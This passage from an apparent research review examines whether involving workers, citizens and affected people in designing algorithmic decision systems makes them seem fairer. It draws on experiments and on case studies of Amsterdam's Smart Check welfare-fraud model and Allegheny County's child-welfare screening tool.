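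| Who decides | Average legitimacy, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| An algorithm | 3.0 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |
| Thirty laypeople from a representative pool who passed the test and discuss the content | 4.2 |

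None of the bodies in the first seven rows discussed the content or had lay members who had passed a test. Experts again beat laypeople, but the best lay jury matched them. Size, the knowledge test and discussion each helped, and their benefits roughly added up. Increasing a jury from three members to 30 made it seem more legitimate, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 did not. Discussion also helped the experts, which put them slightly ahead on ratings. But when participants had to choose between two bodies, they picked the best lay juries about as often as the best experts.

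These results suggest that a hospital could address doubts about its 12 nurses by drawing them by lot from every shift, teaching them how scheduling rules work, letting them debate, and telling the rest of the staff it had done so. However, the experiment tested hypothetical bodies that enforce rules, and a group that writes the rules might need to seem competent in other ways.

People also disagree about who counts as a trustworthy expert. Democrats preferred the best expert panel to the best lay jury, Republicans preferred the lay jury, and independents rated the two about equally. Yet Republicans also rated most lay juries higher when their members had passed the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans objected to who the experts were, not to expertise itself. Nurses might similarly distrust a scheduling consultant because management hired her.

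Some doubts about the consistency of lay juries may be unwarranted. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) gave jurors new pseudonyms so that the same group could judge similar cases without realising that its members had worked together before. The juries were about as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion pushed them towards more extreme verdicts. Consistency is only part of competence, since a jury can make the same mistake every time.

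### Ability, goodwill and integrity

Seeming competent may matter because it makes a process seem fair as well as effective. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied what people thought of using AI to find illegal holiday rentals, with scenarios based on a system that Amsterdam had proposed but not put into use. They interviewed 21 people who had let their own homes to tourists, then gave 223 online participants a description of a similar, hypothetical system. In one version, the AI sent warning letters to property owners by itself. In the other, it flagged suspicious properties and a civil servant decided whether to send a letter.

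Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people concerned) and integrity, and then rated how fair the process was. The civil servant's involvement raised all three ratings and was associated with a 1.25-point rise in perceived fairness on a seven-point scale. When Yurrita and colleagues analysed the three ratings together, each extra point of ability was associated with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of integrity with 0.63 more. Benevolence had no clear association with fairness in that analysis.

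The result for benevolence fits poorly with the group-value account, which holds that people look for signs that those in charge care about them. A defender could answer that integrity captures part of that account, which also stresses neutrality and honesty. Participants rated benevolence low even when a civil servant decided (an average of −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3), so the experiment shows little about decision-makers who seem kind.

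Yurrita and colleagues also estimated that 1.40 points of the civil servant's effect on fairness passed through ratings of ability and 1.23 through ratings of integrity. These can't be separate effects, because they total 2.63 points, more than twice the whole effect. People who thought the decision-maker capable presumably tended to think it principled too. The researchers varied who decided, not how able or honest people believed the decision-maker to be, so some participants may have found the process fair for another reason and rated the decision-maker more highly as a result.

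In the experiment on Kim's loan, human oversight did not change how fair the procedure seemed. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this is because the bank employee only checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence, whereas the civil servant made the final decision on every flagged property.

In the interviews, most of the landlords took human involvement to mean someone correcting the AI's mistakes when it makes a decision. Only three of the 21 were interested in how people had shaped the training data or the system's development. Telling landlords that other landlords had helped design the system might therefore do less to make it seem competent than telling them that a civil servant reads every file.

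### When participants doubt themselves

Participants may also doubt their own competence. On the control account, a nurse who cannot tell a good scheduling rule from a bad one has little reason to value a say, even if the hospital promises to adopt whatever she suggests. She might prefer to send a colleague who understands the software. On the group-value account, an invitation can still show respect, provided that the hospital does not seem to be asking her for something she can't give.

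Nobody seems to have tested whether self-doubt weakens the effect of having a say. But Hunton and Beeler found that accounting workers were keener to take part if they believed they could contribute effectively. If design workshops attract confident people in the same way, interviews with participants will miss those who most doubt that they belong there.

Self-doubt can also raise fairness ratings for a bad reason. Some people in the snack-sharing study blamed themselves for poor results. Someone who does not understand how an algorithm works will struggle to tell whether she or the algorithm caused a poor result. Her rating might well fall if she learned more, but that would not mean participation had failed.

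The evidence on knowledge of algorithms is thin. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites earlier work in which people's own estimates of their AI literacy affected perceived informational fairness, meaning how fair they found the information they received. That finding doesn't extend to overall fairness, and people may misjudge their own literacy. In the holiday-rental interviews, people who knew little about AI often needed an example to understand what technical terms meant in practice, so Yurrita and colleagues put a worked example in their survey. A design workshop can use worked examples too. A nurse who can't interpret "weight on seniority: 0.4" can easily say what is wrong with the schedule the software produces for last December under that rule.

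### Why stake works in both directions

People with a lot to lose from a system have equally good reason to want a say in it and to judge it by what it gives them. The clerks in Hunton and Price's study rated a procedure as fairer when they expected to use the result, which fits the idea that people care more about a process when it affects them. More recent work shows that people's judgments of a process depend strongly on its outcome.

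Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, analysed responses from 929 people in Germany who tried what the researchers described as an AI system for allocating work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants read that 40 others were taking part at the same time, and watched a countdown while these people supposedly joined. Neither the AI nor the 40 others existed. In each of the four scenarios, participants answered questions about what they wanted and then learned what they had got. Everyone received their preferred option in two randomly chosen scenarios and something else in the other two.

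Getting their preferred option raised participants' ratings of the procedure by 0.83 points and of the allocation by 1.44, both on scales from 1 to 5. It also increased their trust in the system and their willingness to accept its decisions. No other factor in the experiment had nearly as large an effect. People thought the AI slightly fairer when they saw a task as mechanical rather than human. Esch and colleagues also gave each participant either a short explanation, a long technical one or none, and found strong evidence that this made no difference on average.

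All the participants stated their preferences before the decision, so the experiment cannot show whether being asked made a bad result easier to accept. They also knew that the decisions would not affect them. Perhaps real losses would make results matter even more, or people with a child's kindergarten place at risk would examine the procedure more closely than people filling in a survey.

Participants rated how relevant each scenario was to them from 0 to 100, but Esch and colleagues did not include these ratings in their main analysis. On average, participants rated working-time arrangements most relevant (53) and kindergarten places least (39). If personal stake magnifies the effect of the result, that effect should have been largest for working time. Instead, the result affected distributive fairness most for allotment gardens and least for tasks at work. This is a weak test, because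 relevance varied much more between people than between scenarios. The researchers have published their data, so someone could check whether the result mattered more to individuals who found a scenario relevant.

People do not even need a personal stake to judge a process by its result. Pan's participants were bystanders who neither wrote the posts nor asked Facebook to remove them. But each step on a five-point scale towards a decision they agreed with raised a process's score by 1.86, so the most and least welcome decisions differed by

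1.86 × 4 ≈ 7.4 points,

more than four times the gap between experts and the jury. Someone with nothing to gain may still care a great deal about hate speech, or about who should get scarce food. Asking people without a stake is therefore not a reliable way to learn what they think of a process.

A simple sum shows how stake can increase the effect of participation while making it harder to see:

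fairness rating = starting point + a × say + b × good result

Suppose that for a nurse who doesn't mind working nights, having a say in the schedule adds 0.2 points to her fairness rating and getting a good schedule adds 0.3. For a nurse with small children, having a say adds 0.6 points, three times as much, and getting a good schedule adds 2. But if her rating starts at 3, she gives 3.6 to a bad schedule that she helped design and 5 to a good schedule that she had no part in.

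Although results matter most, participation may matter as much to people with a lot at stake as to anyone else. But their ratings will vary widely for reasons unrelated to participation, so a small study could easily miss an effect of 0.6 among them. Adding the effects of results and participation is also too simple if, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld found, a fair procedure matters more to people who get a bad result. In that case, having a say would raise a worker's rating by more than 0.6 when her schedule is bad and by less when it is good.

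### Four combinations of expertise and stake

Expertise and stake often go together, because people learn about a system by living with it. A nurse who works nights brings useful knowledge of those shifts to a workshop, but her stake in the outcome gives colleagues a reason to suspect her of writing rules that favor herself. Researchers can rarely separate the effects of expertise and stake in case studies. The food charity's staff, for example, knew the most about the service and also had to live with the algorithm every day.

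The table below uses knowledge of the setting as the measure of expertise.

| Expertise | Stake | Example | Does having a say make the system seem fairer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A nurse whose shifts the software assigns | Tested directly, but only on office software |
| High | Low | A retired nurse who advises on the rules | Tested directly, but only on office software |
| Low | Low | A student who tries out the software for a study | Known only by inference, from studies in which people judged cases or changed results |
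| Low | High | A patient whose care depends on who is on duty | Not tested |

Both direct tests come from Hunton and Price's payroll experiment, which included clerks who did not expect to use the new screen. Even the clerks who did expect to use it had little to lose, and there are doubts about Hunton's data. The food charity study includes interviews with staff and recipient organisations, who had both knowledge and a stake, but it had no comparison group.

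People with little expertise and little at stake are the easiest to recruit, so they dominate laboratory and online research. Fan and Zhang's jurors, who judged posts, and the people who shared out snacks had a real say, and this seems to have improved their opinion of the process. But neither group helped write an algorithm's rules, so any claim about how they would have viewed a system they had designed is a guess, though a reasonable one.

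The missing combination, a large personal stake and no knowledge of how the organisation works, is the most important one for public services. People who claim benefits, apply for loans or eat donated food may be in this position. Neither the food charity's clients nor Kiva's borrowers took part in those projects. Wang and colleagues studied workers with a stake in a qualification but gave them no say in the algorithm.

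Research on courts gives some idea of what to expect, since most litigants know little law and have a lot at stake. They respond to how fair a procedure seems, even in very high-stakes arbitration. However, a court asks a litigant to tell her own story, which she knows better than anyone. In a design workshop, participants choose rules for everyone, which may leave a benefit claimant less sure of herself. She might badly want influence, doubt that she could use it well, and then judge the system by her next payment.

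An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers can't assign 20 years' experience on a ward at random, but they can randomly assign an hour's training, the size of a payment that depends on the algorithm, and a say in its rules. To test whether having a say matters more when the stakes are high, they would compare its effect at high stakes with its effect at low stakes. With groups of equal size, the standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall effect of having a say, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would take four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect itself.

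## Deployed systems and workplace surveys

Welfare claimants and parents under investigation have a lot to lose from an algorithm and often know little about how the agency behind it works. Governments have consulted such people, or organisations that speak for them, about real systems. These cases have no comparison groups, and hardly anyone measured perceived fairness, but unlike the experiments, they include people who do not want the system at all.

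### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Caseworkers had been choosing which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would lead to fewer investigations and catch more errors.

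Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients. In autumn 2021, two years into the project, officials presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. Two more meetings did not change the members' minds.

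In March 2022 the Participation Council formally advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud, and objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. They also thought the system disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would have to process the personal data of about 970 honest applicants to find 30 dishonest ones.

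The developers removed age and some other variables, and the city went ahead with the model. The Participation Council could influence what went into the model but could not reject it. Applicants had even less say. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public description of Smart Check, states that the model processed every application and an employee reviewed those it flagged. It mentions no way for an applicant to opt out.

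### How the pilot ended

The city wanted each group of applicants to bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. For each group, it calculated

number wrongly flagged ÷ number of applicants.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the first version of the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of those with it. But a different measure of fairness suggests the opposite bias. Of the Dutch applicants whom the model flagged, 39.6 per cent had done nothing to justify an investigation, compared with 33.3 per cent of those without Dutch nationality. Choosing between these measures is a question of values, the kind that participatory design is supposed to put to stakeholders, but in this case the city made the choice.

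The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which removed most of the bias against foreign nationals in tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreign nationals, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city says that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms. But Lighthouse Reports, using totals that the city had calculated for it, found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate.

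Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

The city says citizen participation played a crucial role in the project's development, but the pilot went ahead more than a year after the Participation Council advised stopping the project. The pilot ended because of its results and because an outside adviser, the digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart, had also recommended ending it. Van der Vliet was not surprised, since her group had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination.

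Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thinks there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system. Its members had reason to be wary. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. But this history makes the case a poor test of the frustration effect, in which people resent having their input ignored, because the members had little trust to lose. Neither the city nor the journalists report a survey of the applicants whose claims went through the model, and some applicants may have been less hostile than the advocates.

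Stopping Smart Check left welfare applicants with a system that was also unfair. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly pick women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet said her group had always called the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living.

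Amsterdam has abolished the Participation Council. The official decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The rules for a new advisory council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) bar former members of the old one from joining. The same rule bars people whose terms on the new council have ended, so it looks more like a limit on reappointment than a punishment. But it also means that if the city proposes another welfare algorithm, nobody on its advisory council will have attended the meetings about Smart Check.

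### A child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses government records to estimate how likely a judge is to remove a child from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The original version used more than 100 facts about each child and gave a score from 1 to 20.

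Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes six meetings that the county held about the project. Three were held early on to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open to the community, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. The county says that this feedback influenced the project throughout. But the project had started with a call for bids to build predictive tools, so participants probably discussed how to use such a tool rather than whether to have one.

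Four months after the tool's launch, evaluators hired by Allegheny County interviewed people from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. They liked the tool and appreciated the county's efforts to keep them informed. This is the best evidence that consultation in Allegheny coincided with approval, but the county's list of interviewees does not include parents under investigation, who could lose their children if the tool made a mistake.

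Parents also have little chance to object to a score, because only the employees who screen reports and their supervisors can see it. An audit by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, summarised by the MacArthur Foundation, found that the tool marked parents with disabilities as risky and that the county had no way to amend past data.

The staff have more freedom. They must generate a score before they decide, but supervisors can overrule it and often do. In the first version, the highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label, yet supervisors sent only 61 per cent of them for investigation.

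### What affected parents and workers thought

In 2018 researchers held workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families, child-welfare employees and service providers. Toi Āria, one of the project's partners, reports in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* that participants' discomfort with algorithms came largely from distrust of the existing system.

Participants in a later set of workshops were more critical. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked 35 people whether agencies should use such tools at all. Most were parents who had been through an investigation or people who worked in child welfare, and many were both. Most lived in New York or California, so their opinions are about such tools in general, not Allegheny's specifically. The researchers worked independently of any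 agency, and two of the seven workshops were for parents only.

Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that the tools would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. One participant trusted the child-welfare system to make unbiased decisions, and 26 did not. One mother said that parents already had to fight the agency, and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Some caseworkers feared being blamed if they disagreed with a score and a child was then harmed. The minority who saw some benefit thought the tools might reduce individual workers' biases until larger reforms were made.

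Many of the participants' ideas would change what the technology is used for, such as using the data to evaluate agencies and foster homes, or building a tool to advise teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family. Other participants wanted the government to give the money directly to families. Developers would not have heard these ideas if they had asked only which variables to include in a risk score.

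Participants answered the same questions before and after the 90-minute workshop. Twenty-six liked or really liked it, but most said it had barely changed their views of the tools. People can evidently enjoy being consulted about a system without thinking any better of it. However, the workshop did not test the effect of giving participants real influence, because the researchers had no power over any agency's tool.

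An hour and a half of workshop discussion may also have worsened participants' opinions of the technology. Stapleton and colleagues write that almost no answers changed, but also that 19 of the 32 participants moved from neutral to disagreement on whether the tools would improve outcomes. These statements conflict, and 19 is also the total number who disagreed, so the reported shift may come from confusing the two figures.

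### What surveys of workers can show

Allegheny's evaluators also surveyed the employees who screened reports, first about two months after the launch and again in February 2017. In the second survey, half were confident that the tool could assess risk, and 61 per cent were confident in the research behind it. Nearly three-quarters occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong, and another 11 per cent often did. The employees worried most that the tool could not account for human judgement or a family's recent progress.

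| Expected effect of the tool on their work | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen it | 44% | 44% |
| No effect | 50% | 44% |
| Weaken it | 6% | 11% |

The share of respondents who expected the tool to weaken their work nearly doubled, but probably only from one person to two, since the published percentages fit about 16 respondents in the first survey and 18 in the second. The questions were about confidence and usefulness, not fairness, and the evaluators did not compare employees who had helped shape the tool with those who had not.

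A survey of workers at many employers could compare what they thought of a new AI system according to whether anyone had consulted them about it. Even if the consulted workers were happier, consultation might not be the reason, because good employers may do more of everything that workers like, including consulting them.

Suppose that 100 nurses work in well-run hospitals, where 70 per cent approve of the scheduling software whether or not anyone asked for their views. Another 100 work in badly run hospitals, where 30 per cent approve, again whether or not anyone asked. The well-run hospitals consult 80 of their nurses and the badly run ones consult 20. Approval among the consulted nurses is

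(80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3) ÷ 100 = 62 per cent,

and among the others it is

(20 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.3) ÷ 100 = 38 per cent.

The survey shows a 24-point gap even though consultation had no effect on anyone. Comparing nurses only with others in the same kind of hospital would remove the gap, but researchers can do this only if they have measured how well each hospital is run.

The influence may also run the other way. Managers may be more willing to consult staff about software they expect staff to like, and may avoid asking about monitoring tools. People who like a system may also remember having had more say in it than they did, as in the older research on software users. Surveying nurses before and after the software arrives would help with some of these problems. Large employers rarely introduce software everywhere at once, so a better test would be for a hospital to draw lots to decide which wards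 to consult first, then compare them with wards that had the same software but had not yet been consulted.

### Token participation and its defenders

Critics have long suspected organisations of consulting people for show. Data & Society (2023), a research institute in New York, traces this worry from the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein to recent writing on AI. Arnstein warned that many forms of participation give people no real power. Mona Sloane and her co-authors call participation extractive when it uses people's labour to improve an existing system. They say consultation is often too brief or too badly designed to give participants any power. They argue that participation serves justice only if it builds long-term relationships and gives communities power over decisions. They and Alex Ahmed warn of "participation washing", in which consultation makes harmful conditions look respectable.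 Ahmed adds that giving people symbolic power can defuse protest that might otherwise have achieved something.

Amsterdam's consultation was extractive in one respect, because the Participation Council's members explained why they wanted the city to abandon Smart Check and the developers used part of that explanation to improve it. The consultation was less extractive in other respects. Members received an allowance, the city explained the model to them in detail, and they published a clear objection instead of endorsing the project. They opposed the model as firmly at the end of the process as they had at the start.

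Some participants in Stapleton's workshops were alert to the danger. A psychologist and attorney wondered whether the inventors of the risk tools were behind the study and wanted to hear objections early so they could overcome them. A parent asked the lead researcher whether the work would benefit families or just his academic career.

Others reply to these critics that even limited participation can prevent harm. Data & Society accepts much of the criticism but argues that people close to a system can spot problems its developers miss, either before it launches or once it has hurt someone. For a master's thesis, *Participatory AI in marginalized communities*, el Moussaoui (2023) held discussions in community centres in poorer Dutch neighbourhoods and concluded that residents offered valuable perspectives that developers otherwise ignore. Amsterdam's developers dropped age from their model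 after welfare recipients and their advocates objected to it.

This reply is persuasive, but it only defends participation as a way to make systems better, not as a way to make them seem fairer. The improvements can also be small. Smart Check without age as a variable was still biased when the city used it on real people. And people who are asked only to suggest improvements cannot fix some problems. If the objection is that the city should not score welfare applicants at all, a better list of variables does not answer it.

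### The power to refuse

People affected by these systems had very different amounts of power, and the people with most at stake generally had the least.

| Group | When officials asked them | What they could change | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Two years into development | Variables in the model | No, they could only advise |
| Amsterdam's welfare applicants | No consultation reported, except through the Participation Council | Nothing directly | No opt-out mentioned |
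| Groups invited to Allegheny's meetings | Early in the project and at later stages | Unclear, though the county reports some influence | No veto reported |
| Allegheny's screening staff | After the launch, in surveys | Could report scores that seemed wrong | Supervisors could overrule a score, but staff had to generate it |
| Families reported in Allegheny | No direct consultation reported | Nothing directly | No, and they could not see the score |

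Refusal has sometimes come from outside any official process. Stapleton and colleagues mention an algorithm in St Paul, Minnesota, that would have assessed children's risk of ending up in the juvenile justice system. Parents and teachers organised and blocked it. They had more effect on the algorithm than most workshop participants could expect to have, but because it never came into use, nobody could ask whether it seemed fair.

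The option to refuse also makes acceptance more informative. If the Participation Council had been able to veto Smart Check but had let it go ahead, that would have been good evidence that its members found the system acceptable. When people can't refuse, their silence may mean only that they see no point in objecting.

There are reasonable arguments against giving a small group a veto. Amsterdam has around 35,000 welfare recipients, and 15 people may not represent them well. A veto also leaves the previous system in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, regrets that the city went back to biased caseworkers without treating that as a decision too. People who are asked to approve or reject an algorithm therefore need to know how well the existing process works, and Amsterdam measured this only after the Participation Council gave its advice.

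### Is perceived fairness a good goal?

A hospital that makes its schedule seem fairer without treating nurses any better has arguably manipulated them. Worse, a nurse who thinks a bad schedule is fair is less likely to complain about it. Ronald Cohen's warning that employers could use limited participation to win loyalty applies more strongly to governments, which can take away people's income or their children. Toi Āria's account of the 2018 workshops recommends greater transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable with algorithms. This is sensible if people are uncomfortable because they misunderstand the tool, but people who are uncomfortable because the agency has treated them badly may be safer if they remain wary of it.

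One way to tell honest persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the method would work equally well for an unfair system. A friendly workshop with good food would work just as well for an unfair schedule. Showing nurses exactly who worked last Christmas would make a fair schedule look better but an unfair one look worse.

Participation can therefore lower perceived fairness and still do people good. A rough way to write this is

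fairness rating = rating people would give if they knew the facts + error.

Suppose nurses rate their schedule 5 out of 7, unaware that it gives new staff most of the Sundays. If they knew, they would rate it 3, so the error in their rating is 2 points. In a design workshop, they discover the rule and get the hospital to soften it. They now rate the new schedule 4. Their rating has fallen by one point, although it is one point higher than they would have given the old schedule had they known about the rule. A survey of ratings alone would make the workshop look like a failure.

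But lower ratings don't always mean that people have become better informed. Ratings can also fall because the organisers were rude or ignored what people said, or because participants heard something false. If we take higher ratings as evidence that participation works and lower ratings as evidence that people have become better informed, no result could count against participation.

A low fairness rating can reflect a mistake about the facts or a different view of what fairness requires, and more information will correct only the mistake. Many people in Stapleton's workshops thought that predictive tools reinforced racism in child welfare. Yet a Stanford University evaluation commissioned by Allegheny County found that the gap between the rates at which the county opened cases on black and white children narrowed after it introduced its tool. This does not show that the participants were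 misinformed, because few if any of them were judging this county, and the evaluation compared periods before and after the launch without random assignment. The gap also narrowed largely because the county opened more cases on white children, and a parent who regards investigations as harmful might not call that progress.

Perceived fairness matters even to someone who cares only about how agencies treat people. One mother in the workshops said that communities "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for help, because they fear an investigation. If parents had good reason to trust the agency, more might ask for help before a problem became serious. The aim should then be for people's opinions of a system to reflect how it treats them.

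Researchers could test whether participation has this effect by asking nurses to rate the fairness of two schedules, one of which contains a hidden rule that an audit has found to harm new staff. Suppose that nurses who took no part in a design workshop rate both schedules 5. If nurses who attended one rate the sound schedule 6 and the flawed one 3, the workshop has taught them to tell the two apart. If they rate both schedules 6, it has raised their ratings without helping them spot the flaw.

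## Why short experiments and long case studies disagree

After a year of meetings, the people who built the food charity's algorithm said that taking part had made it fairer. In online experiments, a 45-minute interview hardly changed people's trust in a vote, and writing an appeal did not make a moderation decision seem fairer. Brief experiments may miss a real effect, case studies may overstate it, or both. The first problem would require longer experiments with more at stake, and the second would require case studies with comparison groups and interviewers who did not design the system.

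### What a brief study leaves out

The charity's participants needed time to work out what they thought. Lee and colleagues report that some felt they had applied their own rules inconsistently in the first few comparisons. One volunteer, V1, sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When he wrote his rules down, he decided that size should not matter, then checked that view against a new set of comparisons. A half-hour online study would probably have ended before he resolved the inconsistency. But learning more does not always raise ratings. Explaining the snack-sharing algorithm barely changed participants' average opinion of it.

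Participants also knew the setting. Many said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, which would not happen to a stranger choosing between Pantry A and Pantry B. But unfamiliarity with the setting does not explain the interview experiment's weak result well. Fulay and colleagues accepted only people with at least a year's work experience and asked them about wages and hiring, which most workers know something about.

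Online participants usually have nothing to lose, and people may care less about a process that cannot affect them. But the charity's algorithm had not yet allocated any food when its participants gave their opinions, so they had not lost anything either. Higher stakes might even make experimental results less favourable to participation, since people who get a bad result tend to think worse of the process.

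Whether participants had real influence is a more promising explanation for the disagreement. The charity's participants helped write the rules, whereas the interviewees could not change the votes and people who wrote appeals always lost. Short studies often find an effect when participants have real influence. For example, people who could change how snacks were divided rated the division higher within about an hour.

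People may also need to see what happened to their input. V6, the volunteer who had lost some trust in the charity, hoped its staff would see in the software how other groups' rankings differed from theirs, and reconsider. But the twelve recommendations on the screen often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see these first choices too.

In the interview experiment, one person who never saw the display of other people's views wanted to know "how my answers would affect everything". Another, who did see it, wanted a guarantee that a minimum number of voters would look at each profile. Interviewees could open their own profiles in the display, yet they seemed to trust the process less than people who saw the display without giving an interview, so seeing a trace of their own input is not enough by itself.

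A long project also gives the organisation time to change. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. When an employee saw that the volunteers' models gave travel time less weight than she expected, she wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from people who complained. Seeing staff reconsider gives volunteers a reason to trust them, and an anonymous online study cannot provide that reason.

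Whether this trust is a benefit of participatory design or a distortion depends on who earns it and whether they stay. A hospital that consults its nurses every year could build the same kind of relationship. But if nurses trust a schedule because they like the visiting researchers, that trust may not last after the researchers leave.

### Effects too small to detect

A study can also miss an effect because it has too few participants. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. In the interview experiment, the estimated effect of the interview on trust was 0.19 standard deviations among people who did not see the display, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.50. Such an interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so

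standard error = (0.50 + 0.11) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.185.

Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the p < 0.05 threshold. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 to reach it 80 per cent of the time):

smallest effect with 80 per cent power = 2.8 × 0.185 ≈ 0.52.

With 181 people, the experiment would often have missed a smaller effect. The last column below shows roughly how many people it would have needed for 80 per cent power.

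| True effect on trust | Chance of detecting it with 181 people | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 1,200 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 540 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 190 |

So the result is compatible with no effect or with a modest one that a hospital might well find worthwhile, but it is harder to reconcile with a large one. If the interview had raised trust by 0.71, as the display did, the experiment would have had about a 97 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A 45-minute interview involves much less participation than a year of co-design, but low power cannot explain why its effect fell so far short of the display's.

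Small studies can also overestimate effects. With this standard error, an estimate must reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, the significant positive estimates would average about 0.49. A reader of several experiments this size would see a few large effects and more apparent failures, even if the true effect were the same in all of them. Some of the disagreement among brief studies may therefore be due to chance.

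### Who joins and who leaves

Lee and colleagues replied to volunteers in the order their messages arrived. They also tried to include a mix of organisations and limited the number from each group, but this still favours keen people. Of the 16 who answered a survey about their background, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree.

Because these participants chose to take part, their opinions are a poor guide to everyone else's, but it is less clear how self-selection affected how much their opinions changed. Supporters of the charity might have thought well of the algorithm anyway, which would leave little room for improvement, but they might also have been quicker to give the charity credit, which would make the change larger.

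Eight of the 23 participants left before the final interviews. If all 15 who finished credited the process with making the algorithm fairer, and none of the eight would have done so, the share falls from 100 per cent to

15 ÷ 23 ≈ 65 per cent.

If half of the eight would have agreed, the share is 19 ÷ 23, or about 83 per cent. Lee and colleagues say that people left because their schedules or jobs changed, so the worst case is unlikely. Even in the worst case, most participants would have approved, so dropout alone cannot explain the charity's good result.

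Dropout changed who was left to interview. All three staff members, five of the six volunteers and five of the eight people from recipient organisations finished, but only two of the six donors did. The final interviews therefore overrepresent the staff, who ran the service, and provide little evidence about donors, who perhaps had the least at stake.

### Wanting to please the interviewer

Participants may guess what researchers hope to find and then say it. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this demand characteristics, and economists call the result a demand effect. *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured this effect in interviews with 450 men in Bangalore, who were either rickshaw drivers or students at an elite graduate institute. In the first experiment, 200 of the men watched the same music clip on two identical phones, and the interviewer said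 that one phone used "my new player". The clip on her player was preferred by 103 men, while 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference.

The ratio was five to one when a foreign researcher interviewed drivers through a translator, and between 1.7 and 2.3 to one in the other three combinations of interviewer and participants. In a second experiment, one clip was obviously worse. Four of 50 drivers preferred it when nobody claimed it, but 27 of 50 did when the foreign researcher said it was hers. Among students, the number who preferred it rose from one to ten.

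The food charity's participants were probably more like the students than the drivers. But Dell and colleagues spent only two or three minutes with each man, while the charity's participants met the researchers repeatedly over a year, and two of those researchers had worked with the charity before. In the final session, a researcher led each participant through the software on a laptop before asking for opinions. Knowing the researchers for that long might make people franker or more polite, and nobody measured which effect it had.

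Most experiments designed to measure demand effects have found small ones. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) influenced what participants in 11 standard tasks thought the researchers wanted. The resulting limits on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis did not change the results. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

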